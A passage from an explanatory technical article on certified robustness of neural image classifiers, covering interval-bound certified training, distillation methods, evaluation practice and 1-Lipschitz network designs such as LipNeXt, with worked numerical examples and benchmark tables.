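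On a single fixed box, the same trick works even for IBP. At ε = 0.5, neither input of the one-unit network can exceed 1, so their maximum can't either. Adding a unit that caps the maximum at 1 therefore changes nothing inside the box, but it lets IBP compute the exact lower bound on the margin, 0.25. Mao and colleagues contrast their workaround with a theorem by Baader and colleagues (2024) that no ReLU network that computes the maximum of two inputs has exact bounds under the triangle relaxation. That theorem can hold only if it requires exact bounds on every box, not just one.

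Mao and colleagues prove a more useful result, which needs no advance knowledge of the answer. They show that a relaxation much weaker than the full layerwise one gives exact bounds for a network that finds the maximum of any number of inputs between 0 and 1. The network compares two values at a time, and the relaxation uses the same kind of inequality that proved the radius of 0.75 above. How a network computes a function can therefore affect how easy the network is to verify.

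Tighter relaxations can also make branch and bound more efficient. Mao and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, branch and bound never needs more pieces with the full layerwise relaxation than with a relaxation of single units, and sometimes needs exponentially fewer. But they count the pieces needed until every bound is certain to be exact, whereas a verifier can stop as soon as every bound is positive. The layerwise relaxation also takes a lot of computation in a large network, even for one piece.

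## Can a network be trained so that the proof becomes easy?

A network can resist attacks and still be almost impossible to verify. In *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, De Palma (2026) trained a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network against attacks with an l-infinity epsilon of 2/255. It had 73% accuracy under AutoAttack, but a branch-and-bound verifier with up to ten minutes per image certified only 1.2% of the first 500 test images. Training a second network with the same layers but a different loss raised certified accuracy on those images to 64%, with 71% accuracy under AutoAttack.

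Certified training replaces the attack used in adversarial training with a bound. For each training example, it computes a lower bound on the margin over all inputs within epsilon and uses this bound in place of the margin in the cross-entropy formula. With more than two classes, there is one such bound for each rival class. IBP, the interval method from the previous section, uses only sums, products and ReLU steps, so the training program can differentiate the bound with respect to every weight and lower the loss by gradient descent.

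In the one-unit network from the previous section, the point (0.5, 0.5) has a margin of 0.75. With an epsilon of 0.5, the worst margin within epsilon is 0.25 and the IBP bound is −0.75. The corresponding losses are 0.39, 0.58 and 1.14. An attack can raise the loss to at most 0.58, whereas certified training minimizes the certified loss, which is 1.14 here. Once the certified loss of an example with two classes falls below 0.69, the IBP bound is positive, which proves that the example is robust within epsilon.

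### What changes inside the network

IBP bounds are loose where signals cancel. Suppose an input reaches the score by two routes, with weights 3 and −2. The real slope of the score is 1, but IBP adds the widths of the two intervals, as if the slope were 5. Weights of 1 and 0 would give the same score with an exact bound. Because this lowers the certified loss, training on the bound shrinks weights whose effects cancel.

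Smaller weights also make the interval at each unit narrower, so fewer intervals straddle zero and fewer units are unstable. The verifier then has fewer units to split. IBP-R, an earlier method by De Palma and colleagues, discourages unstable units directly by adding a penalty to adversarial training. For a unit whose input ranges from l to u, the penalty is proportional to −l·u if the unit is unstable and zero otherwise. The product −l·u is twice the area of the triangle in the triangle relaxation.

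These changes lower clean accuracy. A stable unit is either off or linear for every input within epsilon, so a network with few unstable units is nearly linear near the training examples. Cancellation is also useful, since the one-unit network relies on it to find the larger of two inputs. That network is already robust at an epsilon of 0.5, but its certified loss is still high, so training would change it anyway. With IBP training alone, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 is about 67% at 2/255 and 49% at 8/255. De Palma's adversarially trained networks reach 88% and 78%.

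The bounds are also extremely wide at the start of training. The usual remedy is to begin with an epsilon of zero and raise it gradually. For a target epsilon of 2/255, De Palma uses 80 of 160 passes through the CIFAR-10 training set for this, and starts from weights scaled to keep the intervals small.

### Why looser bounds train better

A tighter relaxation overstates the danger less, so it ought to interfere less with training. In practice, the loosest one usually gives the best results. Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021), in *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, compared IBP with four tighter relaxations, using each one for both training and certification:

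- hBox keeps exact formulas for stable units and uses intervals for unstable ones.
- DeepZ confines each unstable unit's output between two parallel lines.
- CROWN uses the upper side of the triangle and chooses one of two lower lines.
- CROWN-IBP (R) uses IBP for the inner layers and CROWN for the last.

They measured tightness by applying each relaxation to the same ordinarily trained MNIST network and taking the area under the curve of certified accuracy against epsilon. The last two columns give certified accuracy after training, in per cent.

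| Relaxation | Tightness | Loss without jumps | Low sensitivity | MNIST, 0.3 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | yes | yes | 86.8 | 29.0 |
| hBox | 1.76 | no | yes | 83.7 | 20.0 |
| CROWN-IBP (R) | 2.15 | no | no | 75.4 | 24.3 |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | yes | no | 69.8 | 22.8 |
| CROWN | 3.36 | no | no | 70.2 | out of memory |

Jovanović and colleagues prove that a strictly tighter relaxation could never give lower certified accuracy if training always found the best weights. hBox is strictly tighter than IBP, yet it gave lower certified accuracy on every dataset, so the optimization must have failed to find the best weights.

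One of their examples shows how the loss can jump. The input x lies between −1 and 1, and the score is 1 + max(0, x + w), where w is the only weight. For any w between −1 and 1, the lowest possible score is 1, which IBP finds exactly. CROWN bounds the unit from below with a line. This line is 0 if the unit's input, x + w, can fall at least as far below zero as it can rise above it, and otherwise equals the input. CROWN's lower bound on the score is therefore 1 when w is zero or negative, but only w when w is positive. At w = 0.1 the bound is 0.1. The gradient there doesn't reflect the jump at w = 0, so following it to raise the bound would increase w, even though decreasing w by 0.1 would raise the bound to 1.

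In the same example, DeepZ gives a bound of (1 + w²)/2, which has no jumps but curves even though the true minimum is constant. Jovanović and colleagues call this kind of dependence on the weights "sensitivity". When the first layer's weights move in a straight line, the IBP bound consists of straight pieces, however deep the network is. For DeepZ and CROWN, the bound is a ratio of polynomials whose degree can grow exponentially with depth. For two layers of 100 ReLU units, the paper's upper limit on the degree is 60,000. The actual curve may be much simpler, but such functions can have many local optima where gradient descent gets stuck.

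The table alone is weak evidence for this explanation, since only IBP has both favourable properties and it could perform best for some other reason. A controlled experiment by Jovanović and colleagues provides stronger evidence. They deliberately loosened IBP by widening every interval by a constant at both ends before each ReLU layer. In other versions, the amount added changed abruptly as the interval moved but never exceeded that constant, which made the bounds tighter but the loss discontinuous. With a constant of 2, the smooth version certified 73% of MNIST digits. The version with the fewest jumps certified 78%, and the one with the most certified 11%, about as many as a program that always answers "1". Tighter bounds can therefore improve results despite a few jumps in the loss, but many jumps ruin training.

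Attempts to repair the tighter relaxations ran into similar trade-offs. Removing CROWN's choice of lower line created a new kind of jump, and removing that jump made the bounds much looser. None of the modified relaxations outperformed IBP. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024) smooths the loss instead. In 2026, the leading methods for ReLU networks still combine IBP with an attack.

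### Mixing an attack with a bound

The loss under attack is too low and the IBP loss is too high, so recent methods aim between them. MTL-IBP, by De Palma and colleagues (2024), takes a weighted average:

loss = (1 − α) · (loss under attack) + α · (IBP loss).

This is adversarial training when α is 0 and pure IBP training when α is 1. For the one-unit network, an α of 0.1 gives 0.9 × 0.58 + 0.1 × 1.14, or about 0.63. A closely related method, CC-IBP, averages the margins instead, then computes the loss once.

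SABR, by Müller and colleagues (2023), applies IBP to a small box inside the set of permitted inputs. It runs an attack and places the box around the point the attack finds, shifting it if necessary to keep it within epsilon. In the one-unit network, the attack may find (1, 1). SABR then centres a box one tenth as wide as the full box at (0.95, 0.95). The IBP bound is 0.15 over this small box and −0.75 over the full one.

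Neither loss is an upper bound on the worst-case loss, so a low value does not prove the network robust. The certificates are still valid because a verifier checks the finished network separately. These methods need a stronger verifier, usually one that uses branch and bound, because their networks have looser IBP bounds than networks trained only with IBP.

The best α depends heavily on epsilon. De Palma's MTL-IBP runs use an α of 0.5 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, but only 0.004 at 2/255 and 0.002 on TinyImageNet at 1/255. Such small weights can still matter because cross-entropy grows in proportion to the size of the bound when the bound is very negative. If the bound is −500, the IBP loss is about 500, and a weight of 0.004 adds about 2 to the total loss.

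Lowering α raises clean accuracy and accuracy under attack. On TinyImageNet, *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* found that certified accuracy also rose at first, because the network classified more images correctly and was still easy enough to verify. Below a certain α, certified accuracy fell sharply.

### Learning from a robust teacher

Adversarially trained networks are more accurate than certified ones, and two methods from 2026 try to transfer some of this accuracy to certified networks. Both use distillation, in which a student network learns to imitate a teacher network. In both methods, the teacher is adversarially trained and has the same architecture as the student.

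De Palma's method, CC-Dist, compares the teacher and student at their last hidden layer, just before the scores. It adds a penalty to the CC-IBP loss for the squared difference between the teacher's values on the clean image and the student's values on images within epsilon of it. Finding the exact worst case takes too much computation, so the method again mixes an attack with IBP. Suppose the teacher's value for one unit is 2, the student's value under attack is 1.5, and IBP puts the student's value between 0 and 4. With α at 0.5, the method moves both ends of the interval halfway towards 1.5, to 0.75 and 2.75. The end farther from 2 is 0.75, so the penalty for this unit is 1.25², or about 1.56.

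Over six runs on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, distillation raised average clean accuracy from 79.8% to 81.6% and certified accuracy from 63.5% to 64.4%. On TinyImageNet, the gains were 2.6 and 1.2 points. At 8/255, clean accuracy rose by one point and certified accuracy stayed about the same. A teacher with only ordinary training gave worse results, so the benefit depends on the teacher's robustness.

AD-CERT, the method in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, has the same form as MTL-IBP but replaces the loss under attack with a measure of how far the student's class probabilities on the attacked image differ from the teacher's on the clean one. Ordinary cross-entropy keeps falling as the margin grows, while this loss is lowest at a finite margin. For example, if the teacher gives two classes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.05, the best gap between the student's scores for them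 is ln(18), or about 2.9. The paper suggests that this makes the loss smoother.

The table gives the clean and certified accuracies, in per cent, that the AD-CERT paper compiled. The figures for IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP come from CTBench, a 2025 benchmark that tuned and reran older methods.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 67.5 / 56.0 | 48.5 / 35.3 | 26.8 / 19.8 |
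| SABR | 77.9 / 63.6 | 52.7 / 35.3 | 30.6 / 21.0 |
| MTL-IBP | 78.8 / 64.4 | 54.3 / 35.4 | 36.0 / 27.7 |
| CC-Dist | 81.6 / 64.6 | 55.1 / 35.5 | 43.8 / 27.9 |
| AD-CERT | 79.2 / 65.1 | 53.7 / 35.8 | 40.1 / 28.2 |

At the two smaller epsilons, the methods that mix an attack with a bound clearly improve on IBP. At 8/255, the newest and oldest methods differ by only half a point in certified accuracy, and most of the progress has been in clean accuracy. SortNet, a 1-Lipschitz network, certifies 40.4% at that epsilon, well above every ReLU network in the table.

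Certified training makes the true robust accuracy much easier to bound tightly. At 8/255, CC-Dist networks average 36.4% accuracy under AutoAttack and 35.1% certified accuracy, so the true figure lies within a 1.3-point range. At 2/255, the range is about six points. The adversarially trained teacher at 8/255 had 41.6% accuracy under AutoAttack, but the verifier certified none of the 500 images tested.

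### How far to trust the ranking

AD-CERT's certified accuracy is 0.3 to 0.5 points higher than CC-Dist's, a gap too small to show which is better. At 8/255, a second evaluation of AD-CERT in the same paper gave 35.6% instead of 35.8%, and the 95% confidence interval for CC-Dist is ±0.5 points.

The AD-CERT paper also ran both methods with the same teacher, software and verifier. At 2/255, AD-CERT certified 65.2% and CC-Dist 59.8%. But CC-Dist's published figure is 64.6%, and the rerun used settings chosen for AD-CERT. The paper acknowledges that more tuning could narrow the gap, so the 5.4-point difference is poor evidence that one kind of distillation is better.

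Older results have the same problem. The table lists SABR at 21.0% certified accuracy on TinyImageNet, but De Palma's comparison includes an earlier result of 25.9%, with clean accuracy also eight points higher.

Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, argue that comparing methods by single results is a mistake. Every method can trade clean accuracy for certified accuracy, so the outcome depends on the trade-off used in each paper. They instead compare each method's Pareto front, which is the set of its results for which no other setting does better on one accuracy without doing worse on the other.

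An optimizer searched for these fronts by choosing all the main training settings together, with 300 trials per method and benchmark. The search used quickly computed bounds in place of certified accuracy, and α,β-CROWN then verified a selection of the best networks. For IBP, CROWN-IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP, this found settings with a better trade-off than the published results in nearly every case. At 2/255, SABR gained more than a point in both clean and certified accuracy, and CROWN-IBP gained nearly six points of clean accuracy. At 8/255, the new settings often did not raise certified accuracy, but they reached a similar level with higher clean accuracy.

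This changes the ranking. At 2/255 and on TinyImageNet, SABR is best for high clean accuracy and MTL-IBP for high certified accuracy, so neither is better overall. At 8/255, all four methods contribute to the combined front. IBP and CROWN-IBP are best at the end of the front where clean accuracy is high, but the differences between methods are small along the whole front. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at this epsilon has stalled.

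They did not test the distillation methods, whose lead may therefore come partly from comparison with under-tuned methods. On TinyImageNet, the new settings raised both of MTL-IBP's accuracies by about two points. If the increase was from the 27.7% in the table, the retuned version would certify more images than either CC-Dist or AD-CERT.

All of these figures may also be too high, because researchers in this field commonly tune their settings on the test images. De Palma did so, and so did Kaulen and colleagues in their main comparison, to match earlier work. When Kaulen and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 search with a fifth of the training images set aside for tuning, every resulting front was worse than the one tuned on the test images. Some of this loss could come from training on fewer images, but the comparison still suggests that published accuracies overstate how well the networks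 would do on new images.

### What interval bounds cannot represent

Better training may not overcome the stall at 8/255, because interval bounds may be too crude. Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, prove a limit for a dataset of three one-dimensional points. The point at 0 belongs to class A, and the points at −2 and 2 belong to class B. The ideal boundaries, at −1 and 1, make every point robust at any epsilon below 1. A ReLU network can easily compute this classifier, but no ReLU network of any size or shape allows IBP to prove all three points robust at every epsilon below 1.

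For example, the score 1 − max(0, x) − max(0, −x) equals 1 minus the distance from zero, so its boundaries are in the ideal places. If x can vary by ε around 0, IBP assumes both units can output ε at once, so its lower bound on the score is 1 − 2ε. It therefore proves a radius of only 0.5, although the true radius is 1.

A different network can narrow the gap but cannot close it. With ideal boundaries, the score is zero at both −1 and 1. Mirman and colleagues prove that whenever a ReLU network gives the same output at two such points, the IBP bounds for some smaller interval strictly between them already include that output. So for some epsilon below 1, IBP cannot rule out a score of zero.

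They see this as an explanation for the gap between certified and clean accuracy, but the theorem is too narrow to support that conclusion. It requires proofs at every epsilon up to half the distance between the points, while a benchmark uses one fixed epsilon. As Jovanović and colleagues point out, Baader and colleagues proved in 2020 that networks with IBP bounds can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired. So in the three-point example, there is a network for which IBP can prove a radius of 0.99.

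Mirman and colleagues have a stronger result for networks with a single layer of ReLU units. The points lie two units apart on a line, with alternating classes, and the network must score exactly 1 or −1 at each, according to its class. With 25 or more points and an epsilon of 0.1, IBP fails to prove robustness for at least one point in every such network, although a one-layer network exists that is robust at every epsilon below 1. The score has to reverse direction at every point, and a one-layer network does this by switching on units whose slopes largely cancel. With 25 points, the absolute slopes of the active units at one end of the line add up to more than 20, while the actual score changes by about 1 per unit of distance, so IBP's interval is wide enough to include zero.

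The approximation theorem avoids this obstacle by allowing more layers. But gradient descent may not be able to find a suitable network even though one exists, and Mirman and colleagues cite a proof that converting an arbitrary network into a form that IBP can analyse is NP-hard.

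## Can a network be built so that a safe distance is known in advance?

We can infer a safe distance from a large margin only if we also know how fast the scores can change. A designer can limit this rate before training starts by bounding the network's Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which the network can stretch the distance between two inputs. If this constant is at most L, dividing the margin by a fixed multiple of L gives a certified radius.

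### From margin to distance

Suppose a network gives an input the scores 2.0, 1.7 and 0.4, so the margin is 0.3. In the l2 norm, moving the input by a distance r moves the vector of scores by at most L·r.

The prediction changes when the leading score has fallen by some amount a and a rival has risen by some amount b, with a + b equal to the gap between them. The Lipschitz condition limits √(a² + b²) to L·r. For a fixed value of this root, a + b is largest when a and b are equal, and it is then √2·L·r. The prediction therefore cannot change within a distance of

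margin / (L·√2).

If L is 1, the example has a certified radius of 0.3/1.41, or about 0.21. In the l-infinity norm, both scores can move by L·r at once, so the divisor is 2L and the radius is 0.15. If a two-class network has a single score whose sign decides the class, the divisor is L.

The calculation needs only one ordinary run of the network. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) puts the check's running time at milliseconds per input, but also shows that rounding errors can make such certificates false.

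### Why the layers' constants give a poor answer

Brau and colleagues point out that every feed-forward network built from standard layers, except attention, has a finite Lipschitz constant. However, computing this constant exactly is NP-hard even for shallow ReLU networks, according to *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (ul Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin, 2025).

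An upper bound L for the whole network is easy to get by multiplying the constants of all the layers, but it is often very loose. For example, if one layer stretches distances by at most 2 and the next by at most 3, the two together stretch them by at most 6.

The network from the section on proofs computes 1.25 − max(x₁, x₂). Its first layer turns the inputs into x₂ and x₁ − x₂. In the l-infinity norm this layer's constant is 2, because x₁ − x₂ changes by 2t when the inputs move by t in opposite directions. The ReLU step has a constant of 1. The last layer subtracts both results from 1.25, so its constant is also 2. The product of the three constants is 4. At (0.5, 0.5) the margin is 0.75, and dividing it by 4 gives a certified radius of 0.1875, which is even smaller than the radius proved with interval bounds.

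The true constant is 1, because the larger of two numbers cannot change by more than whichever of them changes most. This constant certifies the full radius of 0.75. The product is too high because no single change is the worst case for both layers. If x₁ rises by t and x₂ falls by t, then x₁ − x₂ rises by 2t, but the fall in x₂ partly cancels that rise in the last layer. In the l2 norm the true constant is also 1, but the product is about 2.29, which certifies a radius of only 0.33.

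Small errors of this kind multiply with depth. If the bound overstates the stretch by 20% at each of 30 layers, the final L is 237 times too large, which makes the radius 237 times too small.

LipSDP, a method based on semidefinite programming (a kind of convex optimisation over matrices), gives a better estimate by considering all the layers together, but the computation it needs grows with the cube of the number of units. ul Abdeen and colleagues reduce the computation by splitting the problem into one per layer. But their theorem shows that the answer for each layer is then the square of the layer's largest stretch, which the simple product already uses.

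Even a perfect estimate would not help much with an ordinary network, because its boundary is close to the data. A designer needs both a network in which the product is accurate and training that makes the margins large.

### Keeping every layer at one

The l2 constant of a layer that computes weighted sums is the largest singular value of its weight matrix. Singular values are the factors by which a matrix stretches or shrinks an input along certain perpendicular directions. If every layer's largest singular value is at most 1 and the activation is also 1-Lipschitz, as ReLU is, the whole network is 1-Lipschitz.

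Limiting only the largest singular value makes the certificate valid but can leave it loose. Suppose each layer has singular values of 1 and 0.5. A signal that lies along the weaker direction in every layer shrinks to about a thousandth of its size after ten layers, but the certificate is still calculated as if the signal could keep its full size. *LipSSD* (2026), which builds an object detector from 1-Lipschitz layers, therefore keeps all the singular values close to 1. A square matrix whose singular values all equal 1 is orthogonal, which means that it rotates or reflects its input and preserves every length. In a chain of orthogonal matrices, each layer scales every direction by its maximum factor, so the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants is exactly the constant of the whole chain.

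An ordinary gradient step makes an orthogonal matrix slightly non-orthogonal. Brau and colleagues group the remedies by whether they change the loss, the network or the optimizer.

Cisse and colleagues (2017) added to the loss a penalty proportional to ‖WᵀW − I‖², which is zero only if the weight matrix W is orthogonal. With a suitable step size, each gradient step on this term replaces W with W(I + ½(I − WᵀW)), which changes each singular value s to s(1 + ½(1 − s²)). A singular value of 0.5 becomes 0.69, 0.87, 0.975 and 0.999 over four steps. Only a few such steps are practical after each training update, so the matrices end up nearly orthogonal, with no strict guarantee. If the largest singular value of each of 32 layers is 1% too high, the network's Lipschitz constant L may be 1.37 instead of 1.

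**A formula in the network.** Training can instead adjust a matrix θ of free parameters, from which a fixed formula computes an orthogonal W. One such formula is

W = exp(A), with A = θ − θᵀ,

where exp(A) stands for the series I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + … Flipping A over its diagonal turns it into −A, which is what "skew-symmetric" means. Transposing W therefore gives exp(−A), which is the inverse of exp(A), and a matrix whose transpose is its inverse is orthogonal.

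For example, let θ have the rows (7, 0.2) and (0.7, −3). Then A has the rows (0, −0.5) and (0.5, 0), because the diagonal cancels. Adding up the series gives

W = (0.878, −0.479; 0.479, 0.878),

with the semicolon separating the rows. These are the cosine and sine of 0.5, so W is a rotation by 0.5 radians, or about 29 degrees. Whatever values gradient descent chooses for θ, W remains a rotation, so the constraint never has to be enforced separately. After training, the program can compute W once and store it, and the network then runs as fast as an ordinary one.

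Convolutions are harder to make orthogonal, because a convolution is equivalent to a very large matrix with a special structure. Several methods apply a Fourier transform, which splits this matrix into one small matrix per frequency, and make each of these orthogonal. The transforms add computation to every layer, even after training. The code is also easy to get wrong. In their paper on *Orthogonium*, a software library of orthogonal layers, Boissin, Mamalet and colleagues (2026) report critical errors in earlier implementations.

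An optimizer can keep a weight matrix W orthogonal throughout training. The orthogonal matrices form a curved surface within the space of all matrices, and the optimizer starts on this surface and moves along it. At each update, it discards the part of the gradient that points off the surface, which leaves a skew-symmetric matrix A, and then multiplies W by exp(−ηA), where η sets the step size. Both exp(−ηA) and W are orthogonal, so their product is too. In two dimensions, this changes the angle of the rotation.

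*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) makes this fast enough for very large networks. Each step is small, so the first few terms of the series give a nearly exact result. For a rotation by 0.02 radians, stopping at A²/2 changes lengths by about two parts in a hundred million. After 100,000 steps of that size, the error could reach 0.2%, so the optimizer replaces each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one after every pass through the data.

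### Making the margins large

A 1-Lipschitz network may still have its boundary very close to the data, in which case its certified radii are correct but close to zero. The Lipschitz constraint prevents ordinary training from lowering the loss by making the scores steeper without limit, since a large margin now requires a distant boundary. But the loss should also reflect the radius the designer wants to certify.

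To certify a radius of epsilon, a 1-Lipschitz network needs a margin above √2·epsilon. The usual benchmark radius is 36/255 in the l2 norm, about 0.14, which requires a margin of 0.20. The simplest suitable loss is the hinge loss, max(0, √2·epsilon − margin), which is zero once the example is certified.

A smoother alternative subtracts √2·epsilon from the correct class's score, divides all the scores by a constant t, called the temperature, then computes cross-entropy and multiplies it by t. For an example with two classes and a margin of 0.5, subtracting a √2·epsilon of 0.2 leaves 0.3. At a temperature of 1, the loss is 0.55, and training keeps increasing the margin. At a temperature of 0.1, the loss is 0.005, and the example has little effect on training. According to Brau and colleagues, higher temperatures raise certified accuracy at large radii but lower clean accuracy.

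GloRo, a method by Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), turns certification into a classification problem. It adds an "abstain" class, whose score is the highest rival score plus √2·L·epsilon. In the example with scores of 2.0, 1.7 and 0.4, an epsilon of 36/255 gives the abstain class a score of 1.7 + 0.2 = 1.9. This is below 2.0, so the original prediction is certified. At 72/255, the abstain class scores 2.1 and the network abstains. This agrees with the certified radius of 0.21, which lies between 36/255 (0.14) and 72/255 (0.28). The abstain class occupies a band along the decision boundary, and training with ordinary cross-entropy on all the classes pushes the examples out of this band.

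A network with a bounded slope cannot have large margins everywhere, so newer losses differ mainly in which examples and rival classes they emphasise. EMMA, the loss used for LipNeXt, adjusts the required margin for each rival class so that training focuses on close rivals. The logit annealing loss, from the 2025 work on block reflector layers, gives less weight to examples whose margins are already well above the target.

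### LipNeXt and its competitors

No known optimizer rule keeps a convolution's kernel (its small grid of weights) orthogonal in this way, so LipNeXt has no convolutions. It treats an image as a grid of positions, each with a list of values called channels. Each block multiplies the channels at every position by an orthogonal matrix, shifts some of the channels by one position up, down, left or right, and undoes the multiplication. Another orthogonal matrix then mixes the channels, and the activation replaces three quarters of them with their absolute values. The shifts carry information between neighbouring positions and preserve length because they only move values.

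Hu and colleagues justify the shifts with a theorem that a convolution on a single channel preserves all lengths only if its kernel has exactly one nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1, which makes it a shift. For example, a kernel with two neighbouring entries, a and b, preserves the length of a single bright pixel only if a² + b² = 1. Two adjacent bright pixels have a squared length of 2, but the kernel turns them into a, a + b and b, whose squares add up to 2 + 2ab. The kernel preserves this length too only if a or b is zero.

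The theorem as stated is too broad, because its proof uses an equality where only an inequality holds. The kernel (2/3, 2/3, −1/3) on a ring of three pixels is a counterexample, since it also preserves every length. The theorem holds when the kernel is much smaller than the image, the case that matters here. In an experiment on CIFAR-10, removing the shifts lowered clean accuracy from 85.0% to 62.2%.

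The table compares networks trained on CIFAR-10 without extra data. The last three columns give certified accuracy in per cent at l2 radii of about 0.14, 0.28 and 0.42.

| Network | Weights | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL | 136 million | 71.6 | 64.0 | 56.4 | 49.0 |
| SLL | 236 million | 73.3 | 64.8 | 55.7 | 47.1 |
| LiResNet | 83 million | 81.0 | 69.8 | 56.3 | 42.9 |
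| BRONet | 68 million | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
| LipNeXt, smaller | 64 million | 81.5 | 71.2 | 59.2 | 45.9 |
| LipNeXt, larger | 256 million | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |

AOL is best at the largest radius, but its clean accuracy is far below LipNeXt's. The larger LipNeXt does worse than the smaller one at the two larger radii. Hu and colleagues attribute this to overfitting on a small training set, and adding generated images largely removes the problem. With these images, a LipNeXt with 512 million weights reaches 92.7% clean accuracy and certifies 81.7%, 68.6% and 55.8% at the three radii.

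So for more than two thirds of the test images, the network's answer is correct and the boundary is provably more than 0.28 away. For the ordinarily trained ResNet-50 in the attack experiments described earlier, the boundary was within 0.25 for 98 of 100 correctly classified images.

Much of the improvement comes from the data. Generated images raise BRONet's certified accuracy at 36/255 by 7.7 points, from 70.6% to 78.3%. Without them, the smaller LipNeXt model, which is similar in size to BRONet, beats it by only 0.6 points. The method of constraining the layers matters less. Hu and colleagues list results for seven earlier methods, all using generated images, and certified accuracy at 36/255 ranges only from 76.4% to 78.3%.

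On ImageNet, a LipNeXt with two billion weights has 57.0% clean accuracy and 41.2% certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255. A separate version trained for a radius of 1 has 41.0% clean accuracy and 22.4% certified accuracy. Hu and colleagues describe the result at radius 1 as a gain of eight points, but the earlier network they compare it with, LiResNet, has only 51 million weights. At 36/255, BRONet has 40.7% certified accuracy with 86 million weights, half a point less than the LipNeXt that is 23 times its size. BRONet was trained with generated images, while LipNeXt was not.

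LipNeXt's clearer advantage is that it can be scaled up. Its training consists of matrix multiplications and shifts, which run well in the low-precision arithmetic of modern processors, whereas BRONet's Fourier transforms need complex numbers. On a machine with eight H100 processors, the largest LipNeXt takes 17.8 minutes for one pass through ImageNet, compared with 10.5 minutes for the much smaller BRONet. On 400 of the ImageNet classes, widening a 32-layer LipNeXt from 1,024 to 4,096 channels, which takes about 16 times as many weights, raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%, with no sign of the gains levelling off. Adding depth helped less, and going from 64 to 128 layers did not help.

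LipNeXt is also the newest image classifier in the October 2026 review by Brau and colleagues. Later work has extended 1-Lipschitz layers to other tasks, such as object detection in *LipSSD*.

### What a 1-Lipschitz network can compute

Limiting every layer also limits what the network can represent, especially when it uses ReLU units. For example, the absolute value |x| always has a slope of 1 or −1, and an ordinary network computes it as max(0, x) + max(0, −x). The first layer has weights 1 and −1 and the second has weights 1 and 1, so each has an l2 constant of √2. Dividing both layers' weights by √2 makes them 1-Lipschitz, but the output becomes |x|/2. The slope is now half of what the constraint allows, which halves every certificate based on it.

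No other choice of weights solves this. If no layer can amplify a change, the output can have a slope of 1 or −1 only if no layer loses any part of the change. A ReLU unit that is off blocks its part, so every unit connected to x must be on for both positive and negative x. But then the network is linear in x and cannot compute the absolute value.

Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2019) proposed an activation called GroupSort, which divides a layer's values into groups and sorts each group. Sorting keeps every value and changes only the order. To compute |x|, the first layer outputs x/√2 and −x/√2 as one group. GroupSort puts |x|/√2 first and −|x|/√2 second, and a last layer with weights 1/√2 and −1/√2 combines them into |x|. Both layers have a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1.

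Sorting also improves the bound in the earlier example, where the product of the constants was 4. A network that sorts x₁ and x₂ and subtracts the first sorted value from 1.25 computes the same function, and so has the same decision boundary, but the product of its constants is 1. The certified radius at (0.5, 0.5) therefore rises from 0.1875 to 0.75.

ReLU can also work if the input bypasses the unit. A residual layer adds its input to its result. In the simplest case, one design computes x − 2·max(0, x), which is −x for positive x and x for negative x, or −|x|. Brau and colleagues report a proof by Murari and colleagues (2025) that 1-Lipschitz residual networks with ReLU can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function on a bounded region. Anil and colleagues proved the corresponding result for GroupSort networks constrained in the l-infinity norm, but it does not carry over directly to l2. Both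 results concern networks with a single output, and it is unknown whether they extend to multi-class networks, which output many scores.

### The problem with corners

Even if a network design can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function, its certificates can still be inexact in a network of practical size. ReLU, sorting and the absolute value all produce functions made of flat pieces. Leino (2023) argues in *Limitations of Piecewise Linearity for Efficient Robustness Certification* that this limits the certificates even when L is known exactly.

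The boundary of 1.25 − max(x₁, x₂) has a right-angled corner at (1.25, 1.25). At (2.25, 2.25), on the far side of the corner, the score is −1 and the certified radius is 1, but the nearest boundary point is the corner, √2 (about 1.41) away. The points on this side at distance 1 from the corner form an arc, while the points with a score of −1 form another right angle.

Extra pieces can round off this angle. Let u₁ and u₂ be the amounts by which the two inputs exceed 1.25. We can replace the larger of u₁ and u₂ with the largest of u₁, u₂ and (u₁ + u₂)/√2. The new piece also has slope 1 and leaves the boundary unchanged. At (2.25, 2.25) it gives 1.41, the exact distance to the boundary. Elsewhere beyond the corner, the certificate is now at most 8% too small.

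The problem grows with dimension. Leino considers a corner where d flat faces meet at right angles, and a cube of width epsilon that touches the corner from the far side. A simple network with flat pieces certifies none of the points in this cube at radius epsilon, though only those within epsilon of the corner are fragile. The fragile points fill 79% of the cube in two dimensions but only 0.25% in ten.

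He also trained networks on two-dimensional data placed exactly epsilon from a right-angled boundary. Two hidden units can represent the ideal boundary, but the certificates covered nearly all the data only when the network had 200. Training adds pieces only where the training examples require them, so a new image near a corner may still get a poor certificate.

Leino proves that certificates based on a Lipschitz constant cannot be exact for every boundary that piecewise-linear networks can form. If the network may compute any Lipschitz function, including curved ones, some version of it always has exact certificates. He recommends developing smooth activations that also preserve the size of gradients.

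The theorem gives good reason to think that flat pieces waste capacity, but it does not show how much accuracy image classifiers lose as a result. In Leino's own experiment, networks with too few units mostly learned a blunter corner, so the wasted capacity may lower accuracy rather than create a gap between true and certified distance. LipNeXt's results don't settle the question either, because its activation is piecewise linear but its last pooling step computes a Euclidean length, which is a curved function.

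### The special difficulty of the l-infinity norm

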